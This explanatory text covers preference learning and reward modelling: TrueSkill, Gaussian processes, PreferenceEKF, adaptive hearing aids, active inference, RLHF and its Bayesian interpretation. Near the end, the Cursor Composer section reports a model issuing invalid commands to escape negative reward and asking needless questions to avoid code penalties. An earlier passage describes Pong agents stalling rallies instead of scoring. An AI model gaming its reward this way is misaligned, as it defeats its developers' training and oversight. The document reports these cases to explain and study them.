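Microsoft built one of the first large systems of this kind to match players on its Xbox Live gaming service. *TrueSkill*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, describes the system, which stores the mean and variance of a Gaussian over each player's skill. A player's performance in each game is their skill plus Gaussian noise, and the better performance wins. This is Thurstone's model with uncertainty about the scores added. Because a match is a comparison with a winner, the same mathematics could rate the "terse" and "full" settings of an assistant, or any other fixed set of competitors.

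The update works by message passing on a factor graph, a diagram that connects each variable to the parts of the probability model that mention it. Each message summarizes what one part of the diagram implies about a variable. Messages run from the two players' skills to their performances, then to the difference between the performances, then to the observation that the difference was positive, and back along the same path. Multiplying the messages that arrive at a player's skill gives the new posterior. All the messages are Gaussian except the one that carries the result, where TrueSkill uses a Gaussian approximation that matches the mean and variance, as in assumed-density filtering.

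On Xbox Live, each new player's skill estimate starts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.3. If two new players meet and there are no draws, the winner's mean rises to 29.2, the loser's falls to 20.8, and both standard deviations fall to 7.2. If a new player instead beats an established player with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1, the new player's mean rises by 5.4 and the established player's falls by less than 0.1. The older Elo system, designed for chess, stores only a point estimate of skill, so someone has to choose how much each result changes it.

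Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with Elo on thousands of test games of Halo 2. TrueSkill predicted the wrong order slightly less often in three of the four game types (32.4% against 33.2% in one-on-one games) and slightly more often in small-team games. The difference was much larger in games that one of the systems had picked as close. TrueSkill's ratings also settled faster, taking about ten games each for the two highly rated players whose progress the researchers plotted.

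TrueSkill passes messages from a match only to the players in it, so the update is local in parameters. Leaving the other players' skills unchanged is exact for that match, because the prior treats all skills as independent. It becomes an approximation in later matches, because once one new player has beaten another, their skills are correlated (about 0.34 in the example above). If the loser turns out to be good, the winner is more likely to be good too. TrueSkill discards this correlation and keeps only a separate Gaussian for each player.

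*TrueSkill Through Time* (Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues, 2008) describes a consequence of updating ratings one game at a time. If A beats B, and B later proves very strong by repeatedly beating a strong player C, the original TrueSkill cannot go back and raise A's rating. Its results also depend on the order in which it processes the games. The 2008 version goes over the same games repeatedly until the ratings stop changing. To avoid counting a game twice, it divides out the game's old message before multiplying in the new one. It also passes information backwards from later years to earlier ones.

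"TrueSkill Through Time" processed 3.5 million chess games between about 206,000 players in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor of the time. The order of games within a year no longer affected the skill estimates. However, the system had to keep every game and its latest message, so its updates were no longer local in time.

### Gaussian processes

TrueSkill can rate only competitors that have played. A language model hardly ever writes the same answer twice, so a table of answer ratings would be nearly useless. A Gaussian process solves this by treating the scores of all possible answers as jointly Gaussian. The kernel, k(y, y′), gives the covariance between the scores of two answers and is usually larger for more similar answers. Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani applied this idea to preference judgments in 2005, using a probit likelihood and the Laplace approximation.

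The kernel decides how far the effect of a judgment spreads. Suppose every score has prior mean 0 and variance 1, and answers A and B are so different that k(A, B) = 0. The rater chooses A, with β = 1. With the same straight-line approximation as before, the expected score of any answer y moves by

⅓ × [k(y, A) − k(y, B)]

A's score rises by 0.33 and B's falls by 0.33. Even an unrated answer's score rises by 0.27 if the answer has a covariance of 0.8 with A and none with B. The score of an answer that is equally similar to both, or similar to neither, doesn't change.

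If A and B are similar, with k(A, B) = 0.9, A's score rises by only 0.05. The two scores were almost certain to be close, so the choice between A and B was mostly chance.

A judgment leaves distant answers completely unchanged only if the kernel reaches zero. The most popular kernel, exp(−distance²/2), never reaches zero, but it falls to 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3, so distant answers hardly change.

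Deciding which answers count as near is harder. If the kernel measures similarity by topic, a click on a short router answer affects other router answers. If it measures similarity by length, the click also affects short answers about printers. Choosing a kernel therefore settles the earlier question of what a click is evidence about, before the user has clicked on anything.

A standard Gaussian process also stores every compared answer, because it scores a new answer by its similarity to the old ones. Each judgment therefore mainly changes the scores of similar answers. But the covariance table grows with the square of the number of answers, and the computation grows with the cube, so the method is a poor fit for a service that receives millions of clicks.

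### PreferenceEKF

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) applies the extended Kalman filter to a neural reward model. The obstacle is the size of the covariance matrix, which has an entry for every pair of parameters. A network with 5,000 parameters would need 25 million entries, and one with a billion would need 10¹⁸.

Their method, PreferenceEKF, filters in a much smaller space. It first trains the network on eight labelled comparisons by ordinary gradient descent and records how the weights change along the way. A standard matrix method (singular value decomposition) then extracts the 200 main directions of change. From then on the weights can move only along those directions:

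weights = starting point + (matrix of directions) × z

Here z is a list of 200 numbers, and the filter keeps a Gaussian over z with a covariance matrix of 40,000 entries. Each new judgment updates this Gaussian once and can then be discarded. To score something, the system draws values of z, converts each into a full set of weights and runs the network with those weights. Randomly chosen directions also work if there are enough of them, and using them makes the eight initial comparisons unnecessary.

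The update is local only in time, because changing a single element of z can change every weight in the network and therefore the score of every output. The method has no mechanism, such as a kernel, to keep a judgment's effect close to the items judged.

Zhou and Biyik tested it on clips of simulated robots, not on text. The 12 tasks came from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded movements, including robots running, a robot hand twirling a pen, and robots moving through mazes. Each method received 60 comparisons after the initial eight. A program generated the labels by choosing the clip with the higher true reward, with random mistakes in roughly 5–15% of cases. The researchers then measured how much probability each reward model assigned to the labels of 3,000 new comparisons.

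The four alternatives were:

- an ensemble of five separately trained networks
- dropout, which switches off random parts of one network to get varied predictions
- a Laplace approximation over the whole network
- Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a sampling method, applied only to the network's last layer

PreferenceEKF learned significantly faster than the first three and about as fast as MCMC (p = 0.064 for the difference). The result was similar when every method could use only five sampled models. Choosing informative comparisons instead of random ones gave PreferenceEKF no significant advantage.

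The speed differences were much larger. PreferenceEKF took 12 minutes, compared with 355 for Laplace and 780 for MCMC, and was about five times as fast as the ensemble. The comparison somewhat favours PreferenceEKF, because the other methods retrained on all the data after each new judgment to avoid forgetting earlier ones. When Zhou and Biyik limited all the methods to the same amount of computation per update, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace failed to learn the preferences at all. MCMC still learned them, but more slowly than PreferenceEKF.

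They also checked calibration, meaning whether, for example, predictions made with 80% confidence come true about 80% of the time. On one walking-robot task, PreferenceEKF had the smallest average gap between confidence and accuracy. It came second to the ensemble on the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities.

The evidence for the method has three other limits. First, when Zhou and Biyik replaced the synthetic labels with judgments from crowd workers, no method predicted them well. Zhou and Biyik suggest the workers wanted different things, which a Gaussian cannot represent because it has only one peak. Second, robots trained on the reward models performed about equally well whichever method had produced the model, so better predictions did not lead to better behaviour. Third, Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward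 models the size of a language model.

The filter is also sensitive to its settings. In the two-weight example, the choice had variance p(1−p), which is 0.25 for an even match and falls as p approaches 0 or 1. Zhou and Biyik instead use a constant 0.07 to allow for mistaken labels. With that value and the prior variance still at 1, w₁ would move to 0.94 instead of 0.40. They also set the prior variance to 0.07, which keeps the steps smaller.

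The constant has the opposite effect when the system is confident and wrong. If the user makes a choice that the system gave a probability of 1%, a single pass with a variance of 1 would move the weight by 0.98 with the p(1−p) rule but only 0.14 with the constant. The smaller update protects the system against accidental choices, but it also slows the correction of a firmly held mistake. In the experiments, combining a wide prior with low noise made predictions improve for a few judgments and then steadily get worse.

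### Hearing aids that learn from a button

A hearing aid has to amplify quiet sounds more than loud ones, and the best settings depend on the wearer, the room and personal taste. An audiologist adjusts them in a clinic, but problems often appear later, in a restaurant or on a train. *A Probabilistic Modeling Approach to Hearing Loss Compensation* (van de Laar and de Vries, 2016) proposes using the wearer's reactions to adjust the device on the spot. The system keeps a posterior over the settings and updates it by message passing, partly because it could run on the low-power chips in hearing aids.

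When the wearer signals approval, the system stores a few seconds of incoming sound and the amplification it applied as an example of good processing, and uses these examples to update the posterior. When the wearer signals disapproval, the system leaves the posterior unchanged and tries a new setting drawn at random from it. This method, known as Thompson sampling, tries probable settings often and improbable ones occasionally.

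Ignoring a thumbs down loses evidence. Suppose three settings are equally likely to be the best, and the wearer dislikes the best one 20% of the time and the others 80% of the time. After one thumbs down for the first setting, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that it is the best from 0.33 to 0.11, and after three in a row to less than 0.01. Under the 2016 rule the probability stays at 0.33, so the wearer has a one in three chance of getting the same setting again each time. The problem gets worse as approvals accumulate and the posterior narrows, because a wearer whose hearing or taste has changed could keep pressing thumbs down and still get slight variations on the old setting.

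There is a reasonable case for the rule, though. Disapproval shows that something is wrong but not what would be right, and the wearer may be reacting to the restaurant instead of the hearing aid. Using disapproval properly would require a likelihood term for complaints, like those Loftin and colleagues built for punishment and silence. An approved recording is much easier to use because it contains the amplification the wearer accepted at every moment.

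That makes approval very strong evidence, perhaps too strong. The likelihood term covers each moment of the recorded sound rather than the button press, so one press can count as a large number of observations, even if the wearer pressed by accident or merely found the sound tolerable. In the paper's simulation, the estimate of one setting had a standard deviation of only 0.001. The examples in that simulation came from a computer model of a preferred hearing aid, not from patients, and the paper includes no clinical evaluation.

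Hidalgo-Araya, Trésor and colleagues (2026) describe a more elaborate successor from the same research group, AIDA-2, in *A Probabilistic Generative Model for Spectral Speech Enhancement*. One of its four modules would turn the wearer's likes and dislikes into an adjustment of the noise reduction. They argue that asking people to compare two settings is unsuitable in daily life, because they must remember how the first one sounded and each comparison gives little information.

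For message passing to be exact, the diagram must have no loops, and each prior must combine with its likelihood to give a distribution of the same type, as a Beta prior does with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. AIDA-2's logistic functions break the second condition when the prior is Gaussian, so the system replaces each one with a simpler curve that lies below it and produces Gaussian messages.

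In tests on 824 noisy recordings, AIDA-2 scored 2.17 on a standard measure of speech quality, compared with 1.95 for the unprocessed sound, 2.22 for a conventional filter and 3.62 for the best neural network listed. AIDA-2 used about 85 parameters, compared with roughly a million for that network. The researchers fixed the adjustment for the wearer's taste at a single value and left the user-feedback module to a later paper, so the scores measure noise reduction. Neither paper tests on patients whether a hearing aid can learn from their judgments.

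### Active inference

Some researchers want to extend this approach from estimating what people want to deciding what to do, and so to replace reward functions altogether. Their framework, active inference, comes from neuroscience. An agent has a probability model of its surroundings and a second distribution, the preference prior, that gives high probability to the outcomes it should bring about. It then chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy:

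G(plan) = −(expected information gain) − (expected value of ln P(outcome | preferences))

A plan scores well if the agent is likely to learn something from it or if it is likely to lead to preferred outcomes. The same formula covers both exploring and pursuing a goal, which often need separate mechanisms in reinforcement learning.

Wen (2025), in *The Missing Reward*, argues for applying this approach to AI agents. Designers of reward functions have to anticipate what could go wrong and write a penalty for each case, then start again for every new task. Human preferences also change, so designers must keep revising the reward function. In Wen's example, a laboratory assistant is told to finish an enzyme test efficiently, but the mixture unexpectedly turns acidic. An agent rewarded only for speed might pour in concentrated base and splash it. An active-inference agent that prefers outcomes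 without spills would measure the acidity first, because this reduces its uncertainty and keeps the later steps safe. Wen suggests that a language model could supply the agent's knowledge of the world.

However, the preference prior works much like a reward function. If it gives a probability of 0.9 to finishing safely and 0.001 to a spill, a plan certain to finish safely has −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.1 added to its G, and a plan certain to cause a spill has −ln 0.001 ≈ 6.9 added. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest G, so these numbers act like penalties, and someone still has to choose them. Wen's agent avoids the spill because its designer included "avoid spills" among its preferences, and a designer who thought of that could also have added a spill penalty to a reward function. The formula's main addition is the value it places on information, which gives the agent a reason to measure before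 acting.

Inference would replace more of reward design if the agent also learned its preference prior from people's judgments. The agent would then need the likelihood terms from the previous section, along with their assumptions about what a click means.

The proposals offer little experimental support. Wen's paper is conceptual, and the free-energy values in its laboratory example are illustrative. Wen acknowledges that combinations of active inference and reinforcement learning have not matched pure reinforcement learning on large problems such as Go, and leaves the claimed energy savings to be tested. Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, apply active inference to computer interfaces that adapt to their users. They expect it to do best where there is little data about each person, but describe their work as theory, without implementations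 or results. Nuijten and de Vries (2024) laid some practical groundwork in *Reactive Environments for Active Inference Agents with RxEnvironments.jl* by building software to simulate such agents. One of their examples is a hearing aid whose user can potentially send it feedback.

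## Fine-tuning with a reward model and policy gradients

Reward-model fine-tuning has a much longer experimental record than active inference. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents by asking people which of two short video clips looked better. Each judgment took a person three to five seconds. With 700 judgments per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 judgments each, with mixed results. The team also used 900 judgments to train a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious reward function.

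*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,832 comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) extended it to general requests from users of OpenAI's models. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking contained between six and 36 pairs, so the dataset held between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped ties. Raters preferred the outputs of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

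### One comparison in the reward model

Suppose the router comparison joins such a dataset. Its entry contains the prompt, the short answer A that the user chose and the long answer B. The loss for this entry is

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

This loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry likelihood term with β = 1, and it has no variable for the rater's identity. It is close to zero when the reward model scores A far above B, and it grows as B's score rises relative to A's.

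Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. Differentiating it gives the step for this entry:

change in weights = α × [1 − σ(r(A) − r(B))] × [∇r(A) − ∇r(B)]

The learning rate, α, scales the step. The middle factor is the prediction error, which is the probability the reward model assigned to the option the user rejected. The last factor sets the step's direction. ∇r(A) is the direction of weight change that raises A's score fastest, so the step raises A's score relative to B's.

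The prediction error is 0.73 if the reward model scored B one point above A, but 0.05 if it already scored A three points above B, so the same click has about a fifteenth of the effect in the second case. In practice, developers average the gradients of many entries before each step. Ouyang and colleagues used batches of 64 prompts, with up to 2,304 pairs, and an optimizer that also rescales the step for each weight.

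In the extended Kalman filter, the gain plays the role of α and shrinks for weights that earlier judgments have already determined precisely. In reward-model training, developers choose a schedule for α in advance. Ouyang and colleagues lowered α to a tenth of its starting value by the end of training, regardless of the judgments.

The pairs from a single ranking are closely related, since each output appears in up to eight of them, so counting them as separate judgments overstates the evidence. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing each ranking as a unit and dividing its loss by the number of pairs, so a ranking of nine outputs counts no more than a ranking of four.

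### Averaging and spreading

Suppose many raters see the router answers, and 70% choose A. Their gradients pull in opposite directions and cancel when

0.7 × (1 − σ) = 0.3 × σ

which happens at σ = 0.7, a score gap of 0.85. The reward model would arrive at the same gap if every rater chose A 70% of the time. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that the averaged scores may match no single person's preferences. The people in the average may not even be users. Ouyang's contractors mostly judged answers to other people's prompts and had to guess what those people wanted.

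The click also affects answers that nobody compared. Liu and colleagues describe the reward model as a network that converts a prompt and an answer into a long list of features, f, followed by a final layer that takes a weighted sum of them. For the largest GPT-3 model the list has 12,288 numbers. If only the final layer changed, one step would move the score of any other answer y by

α × [1 − σ(r(A) − r(B))] × [f(A)·f(y) − f(B)·f(y)]

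The dot product f(A)·f(y) is large when the network represents the two texts similarly. This is the Gaussian process update from the previous section in another form, with the dot product as the kernel. The kernel comes from the network's earlier training on text, not from a designer's choice, and it changes with every step because developers usually train the whole network and not just the final layer. A click in favor of a short answer about a router might even raise the scores of curt replies to people who have just lost a relative.

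### The objective

When reward-model training ends, developers freeze the weights. Comparisons leave the zero point of the scores open, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores until the contractors' own sample answers averaged zero. The policy then generated answers to about 31,000 prompts for which the researchers had collected no judgments, and the reward model scored each complete answer. The policy's weights change so as to increase

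J = E[r(x, y)] − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, x is a prompt and y is an answer drawn from the policy. The first term is the average reward-model score. The second is the KL divergence from the reference model, averaged over prompts and multiplied by its weight τ. For a single sampled answer, the two terms combine into a penalized reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − τ × log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

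According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from settling on one kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

To see what τ does, suppose the reference model gives the short router answer one time in ten and the long one otherwise, and the reward model puts the short answer 2.2 points ahead. As the short answer becomes more common, its penalty grows. There is nothing more to gain once both answers have the same penalized reward. With τ = 1, this happens when the policy gives each answer half the time:

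- short answer: 2.2 − ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.59
- long answer: 0 − ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.59

The short answer's share would rise to only 25% with τ = 2, and to 90% with τ = 0.5. Ouyang and colleagues used τ = 0.02, at which the best policy in this example would practically never give the long answer. At such a low value, how far the policy moves presumably depends on the length of training as well as the penalty. The best policy for a given τ also has a Bayesian interpretation, explained in the next section.

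### The policy gradient

Nobody can calculate J exactly, because it averages over every possible answer. Developers estimate its gradient from samples instead. The derivation, which Lambert sets out in full, relies on the identity ∇π = π × ∇log π. This turns the gradient of an average into an average that samples can estimate:

∇J = E[(R(x, y) − b) × ∇log π(y|x)]

The factor ∇log π(y|x) is the direction in the policy's weights that makes answer y more probable. The factor in front of it sets the sign and size of the update, so the answer becomes more probable if the penalized reward R exceeds the baseline b and less probable if R is below b.

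The baseline doesn't change the average gradient, but it removes much of the noise in the gradient estimate. Suppose a single number z controls the policy, which gives the short answer with probability σ(z), currently 0.1. Each short answer sampled contributes 0.9 times its reward to the gradient for z, and each long answer contributes −0.1 times its reward.

| Scores (short, long) | Baseline | Push from a short answer | Push from a long answer | Average push |
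|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2, 0 | none | 1.98 | 0 | 0.198 |
| 102.2, 100 | none | 91.98 | −10 | 0.198 |
| 102.2, 100 | 100.22 (the average score) | 1.78 | 0.02 | 0.198 |

Both pairs of scores fit the raters' comparisons equally well. But without a baseline, the second pair produces very large gradient terms in opposite directions, and estimating their small average would take an enormous number of samples.

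The arbitrary constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so the baseline should too. Stiennon and Ouyang used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains another network to predict the reward. Some newer algorithms instead generate several answers to the same prompt and compare each one's reward with the group's average.

PPO also limits how far each batch of samples can move the policy. In Ouyang's version, once a piece of text has become 20% more probable than when the policy generated it, that sample stops increasing the text's probability.

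Raters judge whole answers, but a policy generates text one token at a time. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the simplest algorithms give every token the same credit. If a good answer contains one clumsy sentence, the update makes that sentence more probable too. PPO uses a value network to estimate credit separately for each token.

### Withdrawing a judgment

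If the user later says the click was a mistake, a system with a Beta posterior subtracts one from a count. With any exact posterior, the system can divide out that click's likelihood term if it kept a record of the judgment.

No such operation exists for the reward model. The step for the click depended on the weights from earlier batches, and every later step depended on weights that the click had helped to change. Subtracting the original step would therefore not restore the reward model that training without the click would have produced. The policy was also trained entirely on scores from the altered reward model. Removing the click's influence exactly requires deleting the entry, retraining the reward model and then repeating the policy training.

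Tracing a behavior back to the judgments that caused it is just as hard. If the trained policy gives everyone answers that are too short, nothing in its weights links that brevity to particular judgments, even though the dataset still records what each rater chose.

Some Bayesian methods, such as PreferenceEKF, share these problems because each approximation depends on earlier ones. A judgment is easy to remove only when the system can still separate its contribution from those of the other judgments.

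### Why train a reward model at all?

A reward model lets developers get more use out of each human judgment. Ouyang's policies trained on 256,000 sampled answers, which the reward model scored without human help. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, and the researchers estimate that the learned reward cut the human input needed by a factor of roughly a thousand. For Atari, a training run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, so using even fewer judgments would have saved little more money.

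The approach assumes that judging text is easier to learn than writing it. According to Chaudhari and colleagues, developers expect a reward model's errors to shrink faster than a policy's as the number of judgments grows.

There is good evidence that reward models can generalize. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the new raters' choices, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had been trained on. Contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted a new rater's choices almost as well as another contractor would have. Stiennon and colleagues' policy, trained only on Reddit posts, also wrote summaries of news articles almost as good as the human-written ones in the dataset.

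Stiennon's policy learned, in part, to write more. Its summaries were longer than the human-written ones, and controlling for length reduced their win rate by about five percentage points, to roughly 65%.

These tests mostly measure accuracy on the kinds of output raters had already seen, while the policy gradient pushes the policy towards new kinds. In one of Christiano's experiments, the researchers collected all the judgments at the start of training. Some agents playing Pong then learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. For this reason, the main experiments continued to collect judgments while the agent trained. This problem is called overoptimization, and a later section covers it further.

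### Other sources of reward

Fine-tuning now uses other kinds of reward alongside those learned from preferences. *Verifiable rewards* come from a program that checks the answer, for example by running code or comparing a mathematical result with the known solution. Liu and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, as a prominent example. The main difficulty with these rewards is rare success rather than noisy judgments, since a policy that never solves a problem gets the same reward on every attempt and learns nothing from that problem.

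A program could check whether the router answer names the right button, but not whether five paragraphs were too many. Liu and colleagues conclude that verifiable rewards don't cover qualities such as tone, helpfulness and safety, so they complement preference judgments rather than replace them.

*AI feedback* replaces the human rater with a language model. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model chooses between two answers by applying a list of written principles, and its choices can train a reward model. Developers can also give the judging model a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain, and use the result as the reward. Liu and colleagues report that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarization and dialogue at much lower cost, but that many systems keep some human judgments as a check on the judging model's biases.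 When AI judgments train a reward model, the loss and the policy gradient stay the same, but the likelihood term describes a machine's choices instead of a person's.

Verifiable rewards have also changed how developers use the KL penalty. Lambert reports that the penalty has become less common, and that many training programs for reasoning models switch it off (τ = 0). This makes sense if the penalty mainly keeps the policy where a learned score is reliable, because a correct checking program doesn't become less accurate as the policy changes.

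Neither Lambert nor Liu and colleagues measure how much of any company's training relies on each kind of reward. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, at the company behind the code editor Cursor, give some indication for its coding model, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, they describe simulated coding environments as the primary way to train such models, with reactions from real users as an addition. They argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Human reactions therefore seem to play a supporting part, at least in coding, but there is still no obvious substitute for them when training tone and tact.

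### Policy gradients from user reactions

A policy gradient needs a reward, which can come directly from users instead of a reward model. Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions.

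In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The policy therefore does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on later suggestions elsewhere in the code. Cursor could have trained a separate model to predict acceptance and hide unpromising suggestions, as GitHub Copilot apparently did in 2022 with a logistic regression on 11 features. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain chose instead to change the model that writes the suggestions so that it would produce fewer bad ones.

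The policy gradient formula holds only for actions drawn from the current policy. Each update makes the old reactions out of date, so Cursor has to release the new model to users and collect new reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. In the terms of the previous section, the method is close to local in time but not local in parameters. A reward model lets developers keep using old judgments, but this method needs a constant supply of new ones, which Cursor gets from the more than 400 million requests Tab handles each day.

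The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. For the same number of requests, programmers would therefore accept almost the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The improvement came from showing fewer suggestions that programmers would reject.

This method uses neither a reward model nor Bayesian inference. It has no prior over what programmers want, no likelihood term and no posterior. Suppose Tab shows the same suggestion four times and programmers accept it once. The rewards add up to 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0, so if the policy stays fixed across all four, the reactions cancel out. A hundred acceptances and 300 rejections would also cancel out, whereas a Beta posterior would be much narrower after 400 reactions than after four.

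Using reactions directly also makes it unclear what a reaction means. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method, which records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who looks away to answer the phone is therefore recorded as having rejected the suggestion.

Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding tasks, learned to exploit such rules. Cursor converts user responses into rewards and can release an updated model about every five hours. In a test against the earlier version, Composer's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. At first, however, Cursor discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, such as a malformed request to read a file. Discarded examples could not receive a negative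 reward, so the policy began to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Discarding these examples was the same mistake as ignoring a rater's silence when silence is more likely after a bad action. Cursor corrected it by counting invalid commands as failures.

A second problem arose because part of the reward depended on the code the model edited. Asking a clarifying question avoided the risk of a penalty for bad code, so the model asked more questions and made fewer edits. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stop it.

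## How much of the reward-model approach is already Bayesian

Cursor's Tab training involves no posterior, but standard reward-model fine-tuning is a less clear case. Its first stage fits the same Bradley–Terry formula that a Bayesian would use, and some researchers describe its second stage, the policy training, as Bayesian inference too. Whether they are right depends on which distribution they mean, because people use the word "posterior" for at least three:

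| Distribution over | Given | Prior | What multiplies the prior | What training normally keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward parameters | Judgments | A distribution over those parameters | The probability of each judgment | The best-fitting values |
| Answers | A reward function | The reference model | exp(r/τ) | A policy that approximates the distribution |
| Policy weights | Judgments | A distribution over those weights | The probability of each judgment | The best-fitting values |

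Direct Bayesian updating revises the posterior over reward parameters, which represents uncertainty about what people want. The posterior over answers determines how often a system gives each answer. The posterior over policy weights represents uncertainty about which policy best accounts for the judgments.

### One likelihood, two ways to use it

The reward model's loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry likelihood, so the weights with the lowest total loss are the ones that make the observed judgments most probable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes reward-model training as maximum likelihood estimation. Direct Bayesian updating can use the same likelihood, but it keeps the whole posterior rather than a single best estimate.

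Reward-model training can include a prior as well. Many developers add weight decay, a penalty proportional to the square of each weight. A Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance s² has a negative log density of w²/(2s²), plus a constant, so minimizing

−Σ log σ(r(A) − r(B)) + Σ w²/(2s²)

finds the peak of the posterior. Statisticians call this the maximum a posteriori estimate. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, define their version of the Bradley–Terry model this way, with a Gaussian prior on every score.

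In the earlier example, the user has one unknown weight for brevity, with a prior variance of 1, and chooses the shorter answer once. Training with the penalty that matches this prior gives a weight of 0.401, which is also the mean of the Gaussian in the Laplace approximation. Without the penalty, the loss keeps falling as the weight grows, so this single choice would push the estimated preference for brevity up without limit unless training were stopped.

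The point estimate and the full posterior make different predictions. If the next two answers differ in length by three units, the point estimate gives a probability of σ(3 × 0.401) = 0.77 that the user prefers the shorter one. Averaging over the full posterior gives 0.65, because the posterior includes the possibility that the user prefers long answers.

For large networks, weight decay is an odd prior. Developers usually average the loss over the dataset instead of summing it. With a fixed penalty, doubling the number of judgments then halves the variance of the implied prior, although a prior should not depend on how much data arrives later. The penalty also pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards the weights learned from text, where fine-tuning starts. The Bayesian reading is exact for a small model with a suitable penalty but only approximate for a real reward model.

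### From a reward to a distribution over answers

The second stage starts with a fixed reward function. For a single prompt, the objective J from the previous section is

J = Σ π(y) × [r(y) − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible policy has the form of a posterior. The derivation takes four steps:

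1. Write r(y) as τ log exp(r(y)/τ) and combine the logarithms. This gives J = −τ Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ))].
2. The expression π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) does not sum to 1 over all answers. Call its sum Z and divide by it to get a proper distribution, π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z.
3. Substitute π* into J. The result is J = τ log Z − τ KL(π ‖ π*).
4. Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match. J is therefore highest when π = π*.

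So the optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/τ)

The earlier router figures follow from this formula. With τ = 1, for example, the short answer's lead of 2.2 points multiplies its starting odds of 1 to 9 by e^2.2, or about 9, which makes them even.

Step 3 also has a practical use. Since the penalized reward J differs from the distance to π* only by constants, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) recommends using J to measure how well different training methods have done.

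Other methods reach π* without training a policy. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) analyses one that generates N answers from the reference model and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/τ). As N grows, the distribution of the chosen answer approaches π*.

### The argument that RLHF is Bayesian inference

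Korbak, Perez and Buckley conclude that Bayesian inference describes this kind of training better than reinforcement learning does. Their argument has four premises:

1. A language model is a probability distribution over answers, so the reference model can serve as a prior.
2. The reward can serve as evidence, with exp(r(y)/τ) as the likelihood that answer y is optimal.
3. Bayes' rule combines the two into π*.
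4. Policy training minimizes the KL divergence from the policy to π*. Searching a family of distributions for the one closest to a posterior is a standard approximation, variational inference.

The third premise is simple algebra. The fourth is true of the objective but not necessarily of the trained model. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) points out that practical algorithms such as PPO optimize approximations to the objective and may not reach π*. A language model may also be unable to represent π* exactly.

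The second premise is the weakest, because nobody observes that an answer is optimal. In ordinary inference, the likelihood is the probability of an observed event, but here the researchers stipulate it. The stipulated likelihood is a valid probability only after they shift the scores so that none is above zero. This shift doesn't change π*, because a constant added to every score cancels in Z. Fan calls exp(r/τ) a pseudo-likelihood and π* a Gibbs posterior, the result of a generalized Bayes' rule that accepts a score in place of a log-likelihood.

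The evidence in this update is a learned reward function, so people's judgments affect it only indirectly. Two reward models that give the same scores would lead to the same π*, even if one learned from 50 comparisons and the other from 50,000. A developer narrows π* by lowering τ, whereas an ordinary posterior usually narrows as judgments accumulate.

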